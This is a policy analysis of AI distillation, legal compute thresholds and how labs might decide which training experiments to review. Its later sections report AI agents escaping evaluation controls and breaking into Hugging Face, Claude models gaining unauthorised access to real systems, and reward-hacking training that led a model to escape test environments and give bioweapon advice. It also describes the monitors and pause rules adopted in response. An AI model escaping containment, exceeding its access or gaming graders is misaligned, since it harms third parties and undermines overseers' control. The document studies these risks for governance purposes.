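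China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day and said that distillation is a neutral method that companies use everywhere, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also said that some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models, and it threatened countermeasures if the US used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state newspaper Global Times, objected that the advisory contained no evidence.

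The ministry is right that distillation is common and often legitimate, as Anthropic and the US agencies also say. But its statement, as Xinhua reports it, doesn't address the more specific charge that the companies used fake accounts to get around access restrictions. The developers of China's openly released models also let anyone download and run them, which Anthropic doesn't do with Claude.

Some of the best evidence that Chinese developers use outputs from American models comes from Chinese documents. In November 2026, Reuters reported on its review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, job advertisements and company and government records, and concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. NDTV carried the report as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

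One of the papers it cites, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in November 2024, describes selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. The researchers built 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to train a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model. At 5,000 tokens per example, one pass through the examples would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, thousands of times less than the illustrative logging threshold. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2025 to write training material in languages other than Chinese.

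The researchers had no reason to make their own work look dependent on American models, so their papers are more convincing on this point than a competitor's accusation. The papers don't confirm the campaigns of 2026, however, because researchers who describe their sources openly are doing something quite different from a company that hides behind thousands of false accounts.

### How much distillation has helped

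The dispute over how much distillation helped is harder to settle than the one over who sent the requests. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The Hindustan Times puts Chinese AI about three to six months behind the best American models. It reports that Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates the gap could almost double without distillation. If so, distillation narrows the gap by somewhat less than three to six months. The article doesn't explain how Khan arrived at his estimate, and a gap in months depends on which models and tests one compares.

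The estimate is at least consistent with the view that distillation helps developers follow but not lead. The White House conceded in an April 2026 memorandum that distillers can't reproduce the full capabilities of American models, though they can make similar models and sell them for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" this way. That is a reasonable expectation for general ability, but it goes too far as a rule, because small student models have sometimes overtaken their teachers on narrow tasks.

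A delay of a few months matters less to a safety reviewer than to a government trying to keep a lead. If an American model reaches a dangerous level of ability and a distilled model without its safeguards follows half a year later, the reviewer has half a year to prepare. Khan's estimate suggests that without distillation the reviewer might have nearly a year.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, offers a rough comparison with companies that distill, because its founder, Zhang Yiming, says it doesn't. He told staff in July 2026 that distillation could help a company catch up but would make it hard to get ahead, according to a Chinese technology blog that the Hindustan Times cites. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind because it didn't distill. This is some evidence that distillation helps, since Zhang has little reason to exaggerate its benefits, but ByteDance also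 differs from its competitors in its staff, chips and priorities.

Other signs are weaker. The Hindustan Times notes that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. Deliberate distillation could cause this, but so could ordinary pre-training, because the web now contains a lot of text generated by both. Chinese laboratories could also be expected to make considerable progress on their own, because more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

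None of these claims comes with an experiment that isolates the effect. A good experiment would train two copies of the same large base model with the same compute budget, one on a leading model's outputs and the other with the developer's own reinforcement learning. Alibaba ran a similar comparison with an 8-billion-parameter student and its own larger models as teachers. Distillation did better than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU-hours. But a student that small has much more to learn from its teacher than a model only a few months behind the frontier does.

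Anthropic says its countermeasures against distillation have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99% and might cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue, according to the Hindustan Times. A company would be unlikely to risk that much revenue over a problem it didn't take seriously, though Anthropic also benefits if its competitors fall behind. The countermeasures may provide a partial test of the US official's view of how important distillation is, because if that view is right, Chinese models should start to lose ground.

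A slowdown would still be hard to interpret, because the tighter limits on chip sales to China that the US announced in November 2026 could slow Chinese developers at the same time. If no slowdown came, the laboratories could still be working through data they had already collected, or could have switched to another American company's model, as Zhipu did.

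## What existing rules count and what they miss

American companies accuse those who distill their models of breaking the companies' terms of use. Whether a distilled model must meet legal safety requirements depends on which compute a law counts, who did the training, and whether the model leaves the laboratory.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, who develop general-purpose AI models and put them on the European market. If a model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total to train, the Act presumes that it matches the most advanced models and so poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

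The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a second figure, treating a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but they explain how the Commission will enforce the Act. Providers of general-purpose models mainly have to document them, follow copyright law and summarise their training data. In July 2026, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) listed 10²³ FLOP as the current figure. The Commission gained the power to fine providers in August 2026.

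Both figures are only presumptions. A model below 10²³ FLOP still counts as general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. The provider of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, though the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to exempt it.

The 10²⁵ threshold applies to cumulative compute. A provider has to include pre-training, fine-tuning, and the training of any existing weights the model started from. It also has to include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data it discarded. If a provider generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The same logic seems to cover failed attempts during reinforcement learning.

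The Commission does not count compute used for safety testing, training reward models, experiments that helped only by teaching the researchers something, generating synthetic data that anyone can download, or training a teacher model. For DeepSeek's distilled models, it would therefore count the compute used to generate the samples but not R1's own training, which made up more than 99% of the teacher's compute.

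For a model that doesn't pose systemic risk, the definition includes only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. A student model could therefore have a higher compute total when its provider checks it against the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold than for other purposes. The difference is small if generating the samples takes as little compute as DeepSeek's did.

The Act treats later improvements to a model differently depending on who makes them. In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pre-training run, and anything the same provider does to it afterwards is part of the same model. If a company gives its systemic-risk model another $8,000 of reinforcement learning, its existing duty to keep assessing the model's risks covers the result, whatever the size of the extra run. On paper, then, the Act has no real gap for cheap post-training by the companies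 with the strongest models.

A scaffold adds no training compute, so it can't push a model over either threshold. Someone who builds one around another company's model and sells the result may be the provider of an AI *system*, which has its own rules. Those rules depend largely on the system's intended use. According to Mayer Brown, the rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, don't apply until December 2027. Scaffolds do enter the Commission's assessment in one case, when a provider contests the systemic-risk label. The Commission advises that provider to describe the tools it expects the model to use.

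### The one-third rule

An outsider who modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of that, the Commission uses a fraction:

**compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model**

The Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed number of FLOP because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so a modifier exceeds the threshold when she trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For Llama 3.1 405B, that means more than 5.2 trillion tokens, whereas DeepSeek's whole distillation set had 4.3 billion.

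Experimental evidence suggests that a one-third compute threshold is much too high to identify significant changes in capability. By Epoch AI's estimates, reasoning training typically gave a tenfold compute-equivalent gain for less than 20% more training compute. An outsider who did the same to another company's model would stay under the threshold. Nvidia's reinforcement learning run for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, one of the larger known runs by an outsider, used about 1% of the compute needed to cross the threshold.

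The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a benefit, because most people who fine-tune models will have no new duties. In its guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the criterion today and describes it as primarily forward-looking. That would be reasonable if significant changes in capability were going to require ever larger modifications, but the low-compute runs suggest that they will not.

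If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a modified systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10²² for any other. Whether a modification makes someone a provider can therefore depend on what the original developer disclosed. Suppose an outsider uses 10²³ FLOP to modify an open model that took 3 × 10²⁴ to train. If the developer published enough to calculate the training compute, the threshold is 10²⁴ and the outsider is well below it. If the developer kept it secret, the threshold drops to 3.3 × 10²² and the outsider becomes a provider.

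The two EU tests also leave a gap. Suppose a company releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵, and an outsider trains it further with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ is over the threshold, but the outsider used less than a third of the original compute, so she isn't a provider by the Commission's indicator. The company's own model is still under the threshold, so nobody has the duties that go with systemic risk. If the company had done the extra training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission.

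For such cases, the Act lets the Commission designate any general-purpose model as posing a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier pointed to this power when he told Pinsent Masons that DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute".

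The Commission doesn't seem to be in a hurry to use its designation power. An internal document gave the criteria for designation lower priority for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Two months later, the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the 10²⁵ threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Tens of models were about to pass that threshold. The EU may therefore soon be examining many models that are no longer near the frontier while overlooking an outsider's cheap improvement to a strong model.

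### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. New York's law began with a different definition, but the final version follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*, and it takes effect in January 2027.

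The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts compute cumulatively, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. It has no provision for synthetic data or a teacher model's compute. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 together took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the Act's threshold is nearly thirty times higher.

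New York's law, like the EU's, treats developers and outsiders differently. Its duties fall on a "frontier developer", someone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model using, or intending to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. On a plain reading, a person who downloads a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and adds 10²³ of her own isn't a frontier developer, because she supplied only a tiny part of the total. The law has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule that would cover her at a lower threshold. It also excludes companies that only build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Nearly everyone who writes a scaffold is therefore outside the law.

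Improvements that take little compute can create new duties for frontier developers. They must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue over $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. The law sets no compute threshold for "substantially modified", so each large developer has to explain in its published safety framework how it decides. A short reinforcement learning run that makes a model much better at hacking could therefore require a new report, but only if the change counts as substantial under the developer's own criteria.

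New York's definition of catastrophic risk can also cover harm from a model used with a scaffold. It excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software only if the model did not materially contribute. A developer that assesses its model without any tools could easily overlook a risk that the law covers.

#### The distillation clause

An early New York State Senate version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, or any model distilled from one of those. In the version the legislature passed in 2025, a distilled model counted only if it cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The 2026 amendments removed the distillation clause.

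The final deletion made little difference to cheap distillation, because the $5 million minimum had already made the clause nearly useless against it. At $2 per GPU-hour, $5 million pays for about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly as much as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model cost about $3,000 to fine-tune. Even if Alibaba had trained a large model on all 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it, the compute would have cost around $260,000.

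The early version would have had the opposite problem. s1 was distilled from a Google Gemini model, and if that teacher met the 10²⁶ and $100 million tests, a $14 fine-tuning run would have produced a "frontier model". The version that passed in 2025 protected university teams in another way, by applying only to developers who had spent over $100 million on training compute, but this also exempted any small company that distilled a frontier model. A clause without a minimum cost or a test of the developer's size would have covered every such student model, however weak.

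### MIRI's proposed limits

MIRI's proposed international agreement would halt the development of superintelligence until developers can do it safely. Its limits, as Ruiloba Portilla describes them, are far lower than those in any of these laws. Training runs above 10²² FLOP would have to be declared, approved and overseen. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP would be illegal.

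The separate limit for post-training makes sense only if it applies to the post-training run by itself, unlike the limits in the EU and the American states, which apply to cumulative compute. Read this way, the proposal is the only one of these rules that depends on how much compute an outsider adds rather than on the outsider's share of the total. Nvidia's run for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, at 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, would be over the limit.

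Most of the cheap results would still be legal. At 40% utilisation, 10²² FLOP takes about 7,000 H100-hours, or $14,000 at $2 an hour. Training VibeThinker-1.5B cost $7,800 and would not need approval.

MIRI's proposal deals with low-compute post-training mainly by limiting the models it can start from. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took more than three times the compute that MIRI would allow, so under such an agreement there would have been no V3 to turn into R1, and no R1 to distill. But a cap on pre-training doesn't affect base models that people have already downloaded, which are the ones used in the experiments that need the least compute. An effective agreement would need to address these models too.

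### Developers' own triggers

Developers can test their models more often than the law requires. The first versions of two company frameworks specified when to retest. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2024 aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since rewritten these documents, so the figures illustrate a method, not current practice.

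The three-month trigger was the more useful of the two for catching gains that take little compute. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning added less than 5% to V3's compute, even by the highest estimate from published figures. Measured in raw FLOP, a developer could repeat it dozens of times without reaching a fourfold increase. Effective compute could in principle rise much faster, since a method worth a tenfold increase in training compute would immediately exceed either multiple. But the developer would first have to measure the gain by running the tests that the trigger was supposed to schedule. The three-month trigger doesn't depend on that measurement, but it can miss large gains for weeks, since R1-Zero's run lasted only eight days.

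OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The framework applies to models that those laws cover, so the legal compute thresholds determine its scope. OpenAI sets out its own view of severe risks in a separate Preparedness Framework, which it says doesn't depend on those thresholds.

Within the legal framework, OpenAI's tiers describe what a model can do. At the second tier for cyber risk, for example, a model can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and at the third, a model with tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. These tiers apply to the finished combination of model and tools, so a cheap method that moves a model from one tier to the next would matter as much as an expensive one.

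OpenAI also treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better scaffolds may bring out more later. This is the right response to results like GPT-6 Astra's 36-point gain from a different harness, but it does not by itself require OpenAI to test a model again when a better scaffold appears.

None of this amounts to compute tiers for internal experiments. OpenAI says it may assess risk during development, but this framework's processes apply to covered models that it has deployed externally, and only in some cases to models it uses internally. An employee planning a reinforcement learning run could not use these tiers to work out from its FLOP who has to approve it. The thresholds in the illustrative three-tier scheme come from EU rules for models on the market.

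### Five experiments under the rules

The table applies the legal thresholds and MIRI's proposal to five cases. It assumes that each model is available in Europe, California and New York. Where the base model's compute is unpublished, the estimates are rough, but only the result for R1-Zero under MIRI's proposal is close enough to a threshold for that to matter.

| Experiment | Marginal FLOP | EU AI Act and guidelines | California and New York | MIRI's proposal |
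|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning | At least 6 × 10²¹ by tokens, 1.4 × 10²³ by GPU-hours | Part of DeepSeek-V3, which is general-purpose but under 10²⁵ | Not covered | Near the approval line by tokens, illegal by GPU-hours |
| DeepScaleR's reinforcement learning | 1.7 × 10²¹ | No new provider | Not covered | No approval needed |
| s1 | 1 × 10¹⁹ | No new provider | Not covered | No approval needed |
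| DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model | 2 × 10²¹ | No new provider | Not covered | No approval needed |
| New scaffold around a model trained with over 10²⁶ FLOP | 0 | No new model, but the model's provider keeps its duties | Model's developer covered, outside scaffold builder not | Nothing to count |

R1-Zero gets the widest range of results. Under the EU's rules it isn't a separate model, because DeepSeek also made the base model. DeepSeek would have to update V3's documentation but wouldn't have to assess systemic risk. Under MIRI's proposal the run could be a crime or almost too small to report, depending on how an inspector counts its compute. The two counts probably differ mainly because the chips were often idle. The Commission avoids most of this problem by having providers multiply GPU time by the utilisation they achieved, and by asking for estimates accurate to within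 30%. An international inspector who can see the chips but not the utilisation figures would find the compute harder to estimate.

DeepSeek is clearly the provider of R1, but it built the distilled model by modifying Alibaba's weights. The fine-tuning used about a five-hundredth of the compute that would make DeepSeek the provider of the modified model. Even so, the distilled model far outscored Alibaba's own instruction-tuned model of that size on AIME 2024, and the Commission could reasonably conclude from this result that the modification had significantly changed the model's capabilities. The guidelines allow for that, since the one-third test is only indicative and the Commission promises to judge each case individually, but the Commission would first have to notice the model.

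DeepScaleR and s1 are less troubling. Both were academic projects on small or medium-sized models, and neither produced anything near the frontier. The EU guidelines give 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP for an unnamed 1.5-billion-parameter model. If DeepScaleR's starting model took about as much, the Berkeley team used roughly a thirtieth of the compute that would have made it a provider. A rule that doesn't cover such projects is working as intended. But the same training would also use too little compute to be covered if someone applied it to a much stronger open model, or used hacking exercises instead of maths problems.

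More of the results in this table depend on who trains the model than on how much compute they use. If OpenAI or Anthropic gave one of its own models a run the size of DeepScaleR's, the EU's continuing duties would apply, and a large enough change would require a new report in New York. An outsider who gave an equally capable open model the same run would have no such duties in either place. Legislators had good reasons for this, since a large company can afford to test its models and can foresee some of what others will do with them. But the Commission justifies the one-third rule partly on the ground that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications would change the risk. If a much smaller modification can change the model just as much, the provider can't reasonably foresee its effect on the risk either.

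### Duties on finished models and review of experiments

These laws mainly govern models that people can use, so a gap in them is not necessarily a gap in the review of experiments. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. New York's transparency reports are due when a developer deploys a model. What the law requires of a laboratory, and whether it complies, therefore don't show whether it reviews risky experiments before running them.

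Some parts of the laws apply before a model is released. A provider that expects to pass 10²⁵ FLOP must estimate its compute before the large pre-training run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold, but it does not need the Commission's permission to proceed. The Commission can also treat a model as on the market when its provider uses it only internally, if that use is essential to a product or service for others. In New York, large frontier developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Only MIRI's proposal would require someone outside the company to approve a run before it starts.

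The difference in purpose also explains some of what the laws leave out. The Commission doesn't count exploratory experiments because they don't directly improve the model that reaches the public. That is sensible for a law about finished models, because counting every failed trial would be a burden with little benefit. Leaving exploratory runs out of a review of experiments would be a serious mistake, because new abilities often first appear in them, as one did in Thinking Machines Lab's experiment.

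Cumulative counting has the reverse problem, because it would send more experiments to review than reviewers could handle. It works well for deciding whether a company must assess a model before release, since the company needs only one assessment for each substantially changed version.

Suppose a leading company gives its best model 1,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on hacking exercises, and the model becomes much more dangerous. Under EU law, the company's duty to assess the model's risks already covers the change. In New York, the company might send the state a summary of the internal risk up to three months later. Under a review scheme that counts only marginal compute, a researcher there could start the run without telling anyone.

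## Where scrutiny could attach instead

A developer could close that gap by counting compute differently. It could also base review on other facts the researcher knows before she starts, such as which model she will use, what she will train it to do, and what it will be able to access. OpenAI and Anthropic both moved toward the second approach in 2026, after models being tested broke into other organisations' computers.

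### Lower thresholds and cumulative counts

The simplest change is to lower the thresholds. MIRI's proposed approval line of 10²² FLOP would probably catch R1-Zero's run, but it would miss VibeThinker-1.5B, DeepScaleR and s1. Catching s1 would require a threshold of about 10¹⁹ FLOP, or seven hours on one H100, which would send nearly every university fine-tuning experiment to a reviewer. MIRI can accept such a heavy burden on researchers because it wants to halt progress toward superintelligence, but a company that intends to keep training models can't.

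Ruiloba Portilla suggests considering a model's size as well as its training compute, because larger models gain more from extra inference on hard tasks. That could help rank base models, but it wouldn't distinguish a risky fine-tuning run from a harmless one on the same model.

Counting cumulative compute, as the EU and New York do, would flag almost everything a leading company does, yet it would miss small models that are very good at one thing. A 3-billion-parameter model like VibeThinker-3B would have to train on more than 500 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Cumulative compute is more useful for deciding which base models to study thoroughly, with some other trigger used to select which experiments on them need review.

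### The strongest model involved

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released AI models. The breach happened while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can attack software. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally and got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to Fortune (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI didn't discover the breach until a week later. Because this was an evaluation and not a training run, the breach isn't evidence about cheap training either way, but it does show how a developer can misjudge which work needs watching.

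Before July, OpenAI chose what to monitor mainly by the type of work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that monitoring centred on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs. The company considered these the riskiest because they could combine advanced abilities with access to tools and networks. That was a reasonable guess, but cyber evaluations can combine them too. According to Diario TI, OpenAI had no monitors for misaligned behaviour running on the evaluations where the breach began.

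In August, OpenAI changed what its rules depend on:

- Its strictest security now covers all work with Astra or with cyber models, and all other cyber-related work.
- Monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
- For Astra, monitoring covers everything the model does with tools, including everyday use by staff.

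None of these rules mentions compute. A 1,000-hour run on Astra gets the same monitoring as a run a thousand times larger. Diario TI reports that by late October OpenAI was also monitoring most work with models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, an older model.

This kind of scrutiny is mostly automatic. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower checks that use more compute. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. For 1,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, that is at most about 200 extra GPU-hours, or $400 at $2 an hour, which is probably less than a careful human review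 would cost.

Diario TI reports that when OpenAI replayed the July incident with the new monitors, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face in the original incident. OpenAI ran the test itself, and nobody outside the company has published a check of it. Monitors of this kind look for misbehaviour, so they could flag a model that breaks out of its test environment, but not one that becomes much better at hacking while doing its exercises as instructed.

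A review rule based on the strongest model should also count teacher models, because a student can pick up much of its teacher's ability in a very small training run. This would flag weak students such as s1, as the distillation clause that New York's legislature deleted would have. A reviewer could clear each of these cases quickly but would see many of them.

The rule would miss gains that begin in weaker models, including student models that outperform their teachers on a narrow task. It would also require a reliable ranking of models, which is hard to produce when scores depend on the scaffold as much as Astra's did.

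### The skill and the training environment

Anthropic's response in 2026 shows how review could depend on what a model practises. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber evaluations. An outside organisation ran the test environment, which a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. These incidents also arose in evaluations, and low-compute training doesn't explain them.

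According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company then paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks it also paused "higher-risk" reinforcement learning environments for those models, which Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reported. An environment is a set of tasks, the tools the model can use and the program that scores its work. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed paused until someone could review them by hand. Anthropic sorted its training by the risk of the environment and did not cite the size of the run as a factor.

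An Anthropic experiment provides evidence that environments deserve this attention. Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 of its real environments in which a model could earn a high score by cheating, known as reward hacking. In simulations, the trained model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it would give advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. Counting FLOP would not reveal whether the training environments were flawed.

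This experiment measured what the model was willing to do, which poses a different risk from a gain in ability. Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to its incidents but doesn't think they were the only cause.

For gains in ability, the equivalent trigger is the skill being trained. OpenAI's strict security for all cyber-related work, for example, would cover a short run on hacking exercises but not DeepScaleR's training on maths problems. A trigger based on skill will fail when training in one subject improves another, as happened in the experiments with password-locked models. It can also fail if a researcher describes her hacking exercises as software debugging, perhaps sincerely.

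Reviewing environments takes a lot of time and labor. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing them faster than its systems could vet them, and people had to resolve every flag. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month while it rebuilt the process. It flagged over 10% of the environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repair. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

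### A measured change in ability

Reviewers are mainly worried about dangerous abilities, so the most direct trigger for scrutiny is a test for those abilities during training. The early frameworks from Anthropic and Google DeepMind scheduled such tests by effective compute and by time. A test result can change how a company handles a model before release, as happened with OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, based on a few days of evaluations in early August and on expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level, at which a model can break into well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI then extended monitoring to everything Astra did with tools and paused work that didn't meet the stricter security standard.

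A trigger of this kind has to go off before the model becomes dangerous, so it needs a margin for later improvements and for progress between tests:

**review score = dangerous score − expected later gain − largest gain between two tests**

Suppose a model is dangerous once it scores 60% on a hacking test. Better scaffolds might later add 20 points, and the model might gain another 10 between one test and the next. Review should then start at 60 − 20 − 10, or 30%. If the scaffold gain could be 36 points, as it was for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, review should start at 14%. Many harmless models might score that high, so a cautious margin can make the test almost useless for deciding which models need attention.

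How often a model is tested also matters. R1-Zero's AIME score rose by an average of seven or eight points a day, so daily tests would have tracked its progress fairly well. But when Thinking Machines Lab distilled a trained model into a fresh copy of its base model, the copy caught up in fewer than ten training steps, so daily tests would have found the new ability only after the copy had acquired it.

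Tests also become less useful over time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Even without that problem, a test can't detect further improvement in a model that scores 100% on it.

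Testing how a model will behave is even harder. Anthropic says its pre-release auditing did not reveal misalignment as severe as its models showed in the cyber incidents. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

Measuring dangerous abilities can be risky. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards so that refusals don't hide its abilities, then ask it to attack something. The Hugging Face breach began with a test like this. OpenAI (2026) also disclosed that two outside testing partners had found models acting beyond the intended limits of their tests. A review scheme that relies on measured ability therefore has to cover the evaluations too, including those that involve no training.

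### Tools, network access and internal users

The natural time to review a scaffold is when a model gets new tools, internet access, or more users. Before the July breach, OpenAI had already used the addition of users as a point for review. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff monitored access, saw unwanted behaviour that its evaluations hadn't captured, and paused access. It turned those failures into new tests, improved the model and the monitoring, and then restored limited access. For Astra, OpenAI required an alignment evaluation before wider internal use.

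OpenAI and Anthropic tightened limits on their models' network access in the autumn. On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI reached the internet through a configuration error. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家. In October, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reported that OpenAI would train its most advanced models without live internet access, using stored copies of web pages and simulated sites. Anthropic had begun to restrict its newest models' access two weeks earlier.

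InfoCom also reports practical objections. An OpenAI security engineer pointed out that training needs many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify this for a company acting alone. OpenAI adopted a less drastic solution than the one Adler had in mind, but still had to build a large indexed collection of web content for its models to use.

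A trigger based on tools would catch a scaffold that gives a model a browser or a place to run code, but it would miss GPT-5.6 Sol's gain on ARC-AGI-3, which came from better memory, and Land's, which came mostly from generating more answers. To catch these gains, a developer would have to retest after any major change to a scaffold.

Control over access is much weaker outside the company. *Beyond Training* rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict a model while it is in use, and finds that commercial technology already supports 15 of them. But fine-tuning can remove the protections built into a model, and someone who runs an open model on their own computer also avoids the provider's controls.

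### The developer as a whole

A regulator could also place duties on the organisation that runs the experiments instead of trying to sort the experiments themselves. An Epoch AI analysis, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, lists this as one option, along with regulating risky applications. Placing duties on the organisation avoids arguments about which FLOP to count. DeepSeek would have the same duties for R1-Zero whether an inspector estimated the training compute from tokens or GPU-hours.

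It would also miss experiments by people outside large companies, including s1, DeepScaleR and Land's scaffold. *Beyond Training* describes a proposal for cloud companies to check the identity of customers who do advanced AI development, which would cover some of these experiments. That might work for someone renting thousands of chips for a month, but a rental of seven GPU-hours looks like any other small job.

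Organisation-level rules leave open what the company must do about each experiment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would become a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI treats that as a distant goal. The proposal's coverage depends on what "frontier" means. A short run on Astra qualifies if the word refers to the model, but if it refers to the size of the run, small runs could still escape review.

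A regulator could also require developers to be able to stop an experiment. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can halt further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an instruction. It works through the systems that run the models, so each research team doesn't have to build its own way to stop experiments. Being able to stop an experiment reduces the harm from a bad decision about what to review, as long as someone notices the problem.

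### The case for compute as a first filter

The strongest argument for using compute to decide which experiments to review is still that the developer knows it before the run, whereas tests and monitoring may come after the dangerous model exists. A compute estimate also doesn't depend on how dangerous the researcher thinks her project is, because she calculates it from the number of parameters and training tokens.

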